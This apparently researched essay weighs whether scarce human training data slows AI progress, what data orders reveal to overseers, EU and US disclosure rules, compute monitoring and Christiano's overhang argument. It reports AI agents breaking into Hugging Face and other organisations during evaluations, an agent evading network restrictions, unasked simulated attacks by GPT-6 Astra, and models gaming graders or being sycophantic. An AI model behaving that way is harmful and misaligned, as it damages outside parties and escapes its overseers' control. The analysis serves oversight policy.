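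The same commenter argues that many copies could make up for slow learning. Suppose a person can learn a job in a year, and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. Ten thousand copies working at once would gather that experience in about five weeks. This works for jobs that many copies can do at the same time and that tolerate beginners' mistakes. The commenter accepts that it would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

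Patel expects AI with human-like abilities within a decade or two, and thinks human-level learning on the job may take 5 to 10 years of steady improvement. So he and Forethought disagree mainly about when models will learn efficiently, and whether automated research will make that happen sooner.

### Reed on data that do not exist

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) goes further, arguing that most tasks have no suitable data to learn from. Better learning methods would not answer this objection. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating or raising money, but hardly any complete records of people doing either. Training on such advice is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Software is an exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself.

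Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to write it down. According to Transformer, Reed thinks that AI research also depends on such knowledge, which people use to judge experiments, run huge computing clusters and make the chips for them. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering an AI system's questions. Even then, he expects months of recording before training could begin, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years.

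Forethought also accepts that AI companies would lack data on most jobs, but thinks they could collect it quickly. It estimates that 1,000 people could record their work in a given job for four months and produce about 300 years of experience. However, no recording would cover more than four months, so the data would show few long projects from beginning to end. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people. Many companies would also have to agree to share data that may protect them from competitors. Forethought suggests persuading them with high payments, or with AI systems that only the company supplying the data may use.

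The collection-time formula helps show how far apart the two sides are. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, reaching today's level of AI coding would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. At 35 hours a week, a million people would need about five and a half years to work ten billion hours. That is more than 16,000 times the roughly 600,000 hours that Forethought's 1,000 people would work in four months.

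The ratio is only a rough guide because the estimates assume different training methods. Reed's assumes current methods, while Forethought's assumes that AI systems have already invented methods at least as efficient as human learning. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive and that Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more, so a 16,000-fold gap is not absurd. Nearly all of the disagreement about collection time could come from different assumptions about how efficiently future AI systems will learn.

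Neither side has good evidence that learning efficiency has been improving quickly. Reed and Forethought both suspect that better data explains much of what looks like algorithmic progress, and Forethought says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from their training data than they used to. Forethought is optimistic because humans show that efficient learning is possible and because AI researchers could try a variety of approaches. One is in-context learning, where a model picks up a skill from material it has just read or experienced, without further training.

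Forethought also argues that a good way of learning should transfer widely, even where a trained model does not. A program trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, a method for learning games, mastered both. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images and robot control. These examples support only part of the argument, because the learning methods still needed a source of data and a way to tell good results from bad ones. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, and the rules always determined who had won. Developers who used Transformers for images had large collections of images.

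### Why Reed thinks simulation is not enough

The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. He expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better at tests without improving as much at the work the tests represent. The systems' designers might not notice, because only customers, voters or other outsiders can reveal the difference.

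Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. This shows that scores on the test overstate how many bugs models fix acceptably, but the progress could still be real. If maintainers always rejected half of the accepted solutions, a model whose score rose from 40% to 80% would still double the share of bugs it fixes acceptably, from 20% to 40%. For Reed's argument to hold, maintainers would have to reject a growing share of accepted solutions as developers train models harder to pass the test.

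In the experiments on written criteria described earlier, false credit in medical training became much more common with a weak judge but stayed low with a stronger one. The success of isolated self-improvement might therefore depend on the quality of its tests. But even a strong judge cannot penalise faults that the criteria do not cover, and in an unfamiliar field, AI systems may not detect what their criteria leave out.

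Reed's other reason is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly how customers will respond to a new product until they can buy it, so no simulation can contain the answer. This argument is strong for markets, elections and wars, but it applies less to tasks such as repairing a program or checking a contract, where a competent person can judge the result without waiting to see how a market responds. Reed makes an exception for coding, where an AI company can learn from its own use of its models, and he says his claim that companies lack the other data is partly a guess.

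That exception matters for an intelligence explosion, since coding is a large part of AI research. If Reed is right, AI systems could improve quickly at writing software while remaining poor at running companies or designing drones. Forethought also expects AI to improve faster at AI research than at work in distant parts of the economy. But Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, while Reed expects a long process of putting AI to work in one field after another and learning from the results.

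AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that self-driving cars also developed through repeated practice but have taken decades, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each version can learn from the road.

The comparison fits surgery or factory work, where a beginner's mistakes can injure people or break equipment. It fits most AI research less well, since a failed experiment usually wastes only compute and time. Office work falls in between, because an agent can practise on copies of a company's files without harming anyone but cannot practise on the company's real clients. The delay will therefore probably differ across the economy, and fields with safe, fast practice should move well ahead of the others.

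### What would favour each side

Most of these disagreements are about things that developers or outside researchers could measure. The table lists results that would be evidence for faster or slower progress.

| Question | Result that would favour Forethought | Result that would favour Patel and Reed |
|---|---|---|
| How efficiently do models learn? | A model masters unfamiliar accounting software with about as much practice as a person needs | Developers still have to build an environment for each new program |
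| Can models use ideas that people have not written about? | A model uses a newly invented technique almost as well as an old one after reading a short description | Performance drops sharply until developers supply thousands of examples |
| Do test scores reflect real work? | Clients and project maintainers accept more of the work as scores rise | Scores rise while acceptance stays flat |
| Can developers find enough experts? | Expert pay stays steady as orders grow | Pay in the scarcest fields climbs and orders take longer to fill |
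| Does learning transfer out of the data centre? | A method developed on maths and code also works on government IT systems and physical tasks | Each field needs its own method and years of its own data |

Some evidence on learning efficiency supports Forethought's view. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar abstract environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. But Astra's score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when it ran with neutral supporting software instead of a version that rival developers cannot use. The environments are also closed, predictable puzzles, so efficient learning in them may not carry over to a law firm or a laboratory. And counting actions leaves out the enormous amount of data the model learned from before the test.

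The reception of a later model looks more like what Reed predicted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he found was negative, despite strong benchmark results. This is one commentator's reading of early reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would work on making its next models more pleasant to use. Reed's case becomes weaker if OpenAI can do that with better automatic graders, and stronger if it needs a large new supply of human judgments.

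## Would collecting human feedback let overseers see progress and respond in time?

A slow supply of human data helps overseers only if they can see developers collecting it, work out what it means for the next models, and act before those models are in use. Companies try to hide their data work, but it is harder to hide than a researcher's unpublished idea because it can involve hundreds of outside workers.

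### Who can see the data work

| Who | What they usually see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Tasks and instructions | The effect on the model, and often the client's name |
| Suppliers | The size, subject and price of their own orders | Orders to other suppliers, and training results |
| The developer | All its orders and its own test results | Problems that its tests don't cover |
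| Regulators | What developers must report, or what regulators request | Most work on unreleased models |
| The public | Official disclosures, job listings and leaks | Nearly everything else |

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real user's conversation, summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises several possible replies. OpenAI uses this work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

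Both companies were therefore still collecting human judgments in September 2026, even though AI judges are much cheaper for ordinary chat. But outsiders learned little about AI progress from the leak. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the sycophancy problem more than a year earlier, and rater instructions don't show how a model behaves after training on the ratings.

Many annotators know less than OpenAI's contractors do. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that job listings often leave out the client and give the project a nickname, and that workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. One project, Spoofy Doo, paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Dias could not find out which company wanted the videos.

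She learned more by contacting workers directly and joining the groups where they help each other with tasks. That is how she found that Brazilians hired through the supplier Appen were checking posts and advertisements for Meta. This was content moderation, not RLHF, but an investigator could learn about RLHF projects the same way.

Suppliers see more than annotators, but each sees only part of what a developer buys. Dias cites an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit, which found at least 30 data-work suppliers serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18. SOMO also found that one supplier made 48% of its profits from a single technology company. A supplier that depends so heavily on one client has a strong reason to keep that client's plans secret.

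Mistakes sometimes expose those plans. Scale AI managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, which ran to thousands of pages and included at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. Overseers can learn from such leaks but can't rely on them, because they don't know when the next one will come or what it will leave out.

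### What an order for data reveals

A request for data can reveal what a company wants its models to do. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and the supplier Handshake asked contractors to upload real files from their jobs, along with the manager's original request. They preferred complex work that had taken hours or days. Anyone who saw what they were asking for could tell that OpenAI was working on agents for office jobs, just as Project Mercury had shown its interest in junior bankers' work.

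The request did not show how well OpenAI's agents could already do this work, or whether OpenAI would train on the files. According to an internal document, the purpose was to measure how well models perform, and testing agents requires many of the same files as training them.

A large order can also be a sign that a model is weak at a task, because developers tend to buy data for tasks their models fail at. If the orders later stop, an outsider who sees only the orders can't tell whether the model has learned the task, the developer has given up, or another model has taken over the labelling.

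The same data also helps some models more than others. Hou and colleagues found that the same reward model improved a large policy less than a small one, so the size of a data order is a poor guide to how much a model will improve. Some data brings little improvement, like the dataset that Lambert's team at Hugging Face bought before they were ready to use it.

Orders are more useful as early warning, because developers have to collect data before they can train on it. The warning might be only a few weeks for ordinary comparisons, but years for work that only a few dozen experts can do. A developer that tried to hire a large share of the world's best red-teamers would reveal an interest in computer security long before its next model was ready, and the hiring would be hard to hide in such a small field. An overseer could then prepare security tests for that model.

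### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary covers every stage of training, including post-training and alignment, so human comparisons are in scope. But developers report quantity only by choosing one of three very broad ranges for each type of content, such as text or images, with all sources added together, and they don't have to give the exact mix. They can describe private datasets obtained from third parties in general terms, unless the datasets are already publicly known or the developer wants to make them known.

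The European Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That threat may make the summaries more accurate, but it doesn't require developers to give more detail than the template asks for.

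The summary also comes late. Developers have to complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a model on the European market, by which time they have already collected the data and trained on it. Developers of models that were on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to complete it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

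Regulators can get more information than the public. The EU also has a code of practice for these models, which The Decoder notes is voluntary. Developers that use the code's *Model Documentation Form* describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data, and give the number of training data points to at least two significant figures. The EU's AI Office can see these answers only if it requests them, and it must explain why it needs them and keep them confidential.

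The form has no separate field for the amount of human feedback. Its sample description of a training process mentions ten passes on "a dataset of human preferences" but doesn't give the number of preferences. The overall count of data points is too imprecise to show the amount either. If a developer reports 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of training data, the true figure could be anywhere between 1.45 and 1.55 × 10¹³. That range spans 10¹² tokens, almost 900 times the size of Llama 2's human feedback dataset, which had 1.4 million comparisons of roughly 800 tokens each, or about 1.1 billion tokens.

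California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires developers to disclose how much human feedback they collected or what kind.

### Human feedback compared with compute

Training compute is a better input for governments to monitor than human feedback. Large training runs need many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Compute also has a standard unit, so a law can set a threshold. Both American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. The *Model Documentation Form* has fields for training compute, to two significant figures, and for the method of measuring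 it.

Human feedback has no comparable unit. One comparison might take a minute or over an hour, and a former banker in Project Mercury took a week to build a single financial model. A regulator could count hours of paid work instead, but that would miss the ratings users give for free and treat a novice's hour as equal to an expert's.

The necessary workforce can also be small. The 100,000 agent trajectories in the earlier example required 200,000 hours of work, which about 120 people could complete in a year. A large AI company could hire that many people directly, without using a supplier.

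Developers that use AI feedback don't even need that workforce. Someone who monitored only human comparisons would have counted none during the training of R1-Zero, and would have missed all the comparisons about harm in the *Constitutional AI* experiment. Monitoring might also encourage developers to replace people with AI judges, since they would avoid the paperwork of monitoring as well as the cost of human feedback.

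AI feedback uses compute, but probably too little for regulators to notice. A judge with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for every token it processes. A million comparisons of 2,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.004% of the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks takes far more compute because the agent has to generate millions of tokens. A regulator that monitors compute is therefore more likely to notice this kind of training.

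Orders for human data would become an even worse guide to AI progress if AI systems surpassed human experts and had to create their own training data, as Forethought expects. Orders might then fall just as progress sped up, and a regulator who relied on them could mistake the drop for a slowdown.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities. Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute, and the size of a training run doesn't show whether the model learned to write poetry or attack computer networks. A regulator that knows about a large run can at least arrange to test the resulting model, and someone who knows about a specialised data order can suggest what to test it for.

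### Does delay make later progress more abrupt?

Some people who worry about AI risk doubt that slower progress is safer. In his essay on RLHF, Paul Christiano warned that avoiding the method would make later progress more abrupt because of a capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing systems have not yet shown but could with little extra work.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* applies the argument to agents. If companies spend billions on larger models but only millions on turning them into agents, they leave easy improvements to agents unmade, and progress comes in a burst when they invest more. Making those improvements earlier would make the burst smaller.

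Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates between 0 and 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. At that later stage, researchers would be able to study dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, and governments respond mostly to abilities they can see.

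The two guesses combine into a simple formula. If a speed-up costs one day now and gives back c days later, each worth v times as much, its net value in present days is

$$V=c\,v-1$$

The table shows the result for different values. A positive number means that the speed-up is worth it.

| Days given back (c) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
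|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's central guesses give a net benefit of exactly zero, which matches his ambivalence about speeding up agents. He leaned slightly towards thinking it was beneficial, partly because he thought later days could be worth much more than twice as much as earlier ones. For government policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times.

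The calculation depends heavily on c, and Christiano expected only some kinds of progress to give time back. Speeding up everything by a day should bring powerful AI forward by exactly a day, so c averages zero. He expected c to be higher where investment is low and can expand easily, and below zero for chip supply. His figure of 0.5 is for agents in 2023, so it may not apply to RLHF or expert data.

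Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already replied to the essay on RLHF. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that there is no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, so people who close overhangs are speeding up AI. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then began training models to reason this way, which made the models much more capable. Conjecture thinks progress was considerably slower during those early years because so few people knew about the technique.

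Conjecture also argues that early gains compound, so a small step forward now could bring a catastrophe much closer. Exponential growth alone does not support this. If AI capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days. The gain moves later dates by more only if it also makes growth faster, for example by attracting investment, as ChatGPT's success may have done. Christiano, by contrast, took the previous decade as evidence that early investment makes later growth harder, because companies use up the available money, chips and researchers sooner.

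The strongest objection to Christiano's position is that nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities are safe in which models, so every attempt to bring out a hidden ability is risky. If closing the overhang causes a disaster, nobody can use the extra time. A commenter on Christiano's later essay similarly objected that his argument assumes the next big advance won't be catastrophic.

Conjecture adds that AI companies gain money and prestige from advancing capabilities, so people will find arguments for doing so, sound or not. A single group can also act on such an argument even if no one else agrees. Conjecture therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone speeds up AI for the sake of safety.

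Christiano's best reply is that hidden abilities don't go away. If one group doesn't uncover them, another may do so later, in larger models and with more money to exploit them. He imagined humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and many more of that era's slower computers. He thought the world would have been safer, because further progress would then have required enormous spending, making it slower and easier to regulate.

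He also distinguishes revealing a model's abilities from creating them. Publishing test results for existing models may attract investment, but people who build models already know roughly what their models can do, so the information is most useful to everyone else. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing it are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any acceleration. One commenter worried that companies would compete for the best scores and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluators replied that they had published only how many agents completed each task, which also makes models harder to compare.

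Whether a shortage of human feedback creates an overhang depends on how the shortage ends. If developers could buy the comparisons they need in a few weeks but choose not to, there is an overhang, because the missing ability is easy to bring out. If experts would need years to produce the data, existing models cannot show the ability with little extra work, so Christiano's argument is much weaker. But developers would keep building data centres and improving pretrained models in the meantime. If someone then found a way for AI to replace the experts, several years of delayed progress could arrive at once. Overseers would have more time to respond if the shortage eased gradually as developers trained more people to give feedback.

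### What gave warning in 2026

The best-known warnings about AI in 2026 came from incidents, outside tests and companies' own statements, not from purchases of human data. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty evaluations dating back to April.

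Tracking human labels would not have revealed these failures, which occurred while agents worked on automated tests. METR, which investigated the OpenAI evaluation, reported that more than a thousand agents took part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Reading 60,000 messages at a minute each would take 1,000 hours, or about a week for a team of 30. If the agents had needed a person's approval for every step, someone would probably have noticed the attack, but the evaluation would have been much slower. Requiring approval is a way to supervise agents while they work, and a developer can leave it out no matter how much human feedback it used in training.

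Outside testing can warn a government body about a dangerous ability before the public learns of it, if the developer gives it access. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cybersecurity risk and began releasing it within days. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a version before release, but its results on attacks the model carried out unasked in simulations became public only several weeks later.

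The table compares how long some responses took. It includes the 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

| What happened | Response | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o | It began to reverse the update | 3 days |
| An OpenAI agent evaded network restrictions during training | OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models | within 5 days |
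| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause | just over a week |
| Anthropic's models began breaking into outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it | about 3 months |
| The EU's AI Act entered into force | Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply | 1 year |
| The EU's AI Act entered into force | Deadline for summaries of older models' training data | 3 years |

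Developers can act quickly because they control the training runs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until late August. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and it also decides when to resume training. OpenAI restarted the large run within about six weeks of the attack.

Governments moved more slowly, and their fastest responses were not binding. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and the largest developers had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. California had passed SB 53 in 2025, and it was already in force when the incidents happened. New York had passed the RAISE Act the same year but could not yet apply it.

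A government that takes a year or more to pass and apply a law needs at least that much warning. Data orders might give that warning for skills that only a few experts can teach, but not for skills that developers can train with ordinary annotators, AI judges or automatic checks. A regulator that already has legal powers needs less notice, but it still has to know what to look for.

Outsiders can see much more when they have access to a developer's internal records, as METR did at Anthropic. But METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and the public saw only part of the evidence.
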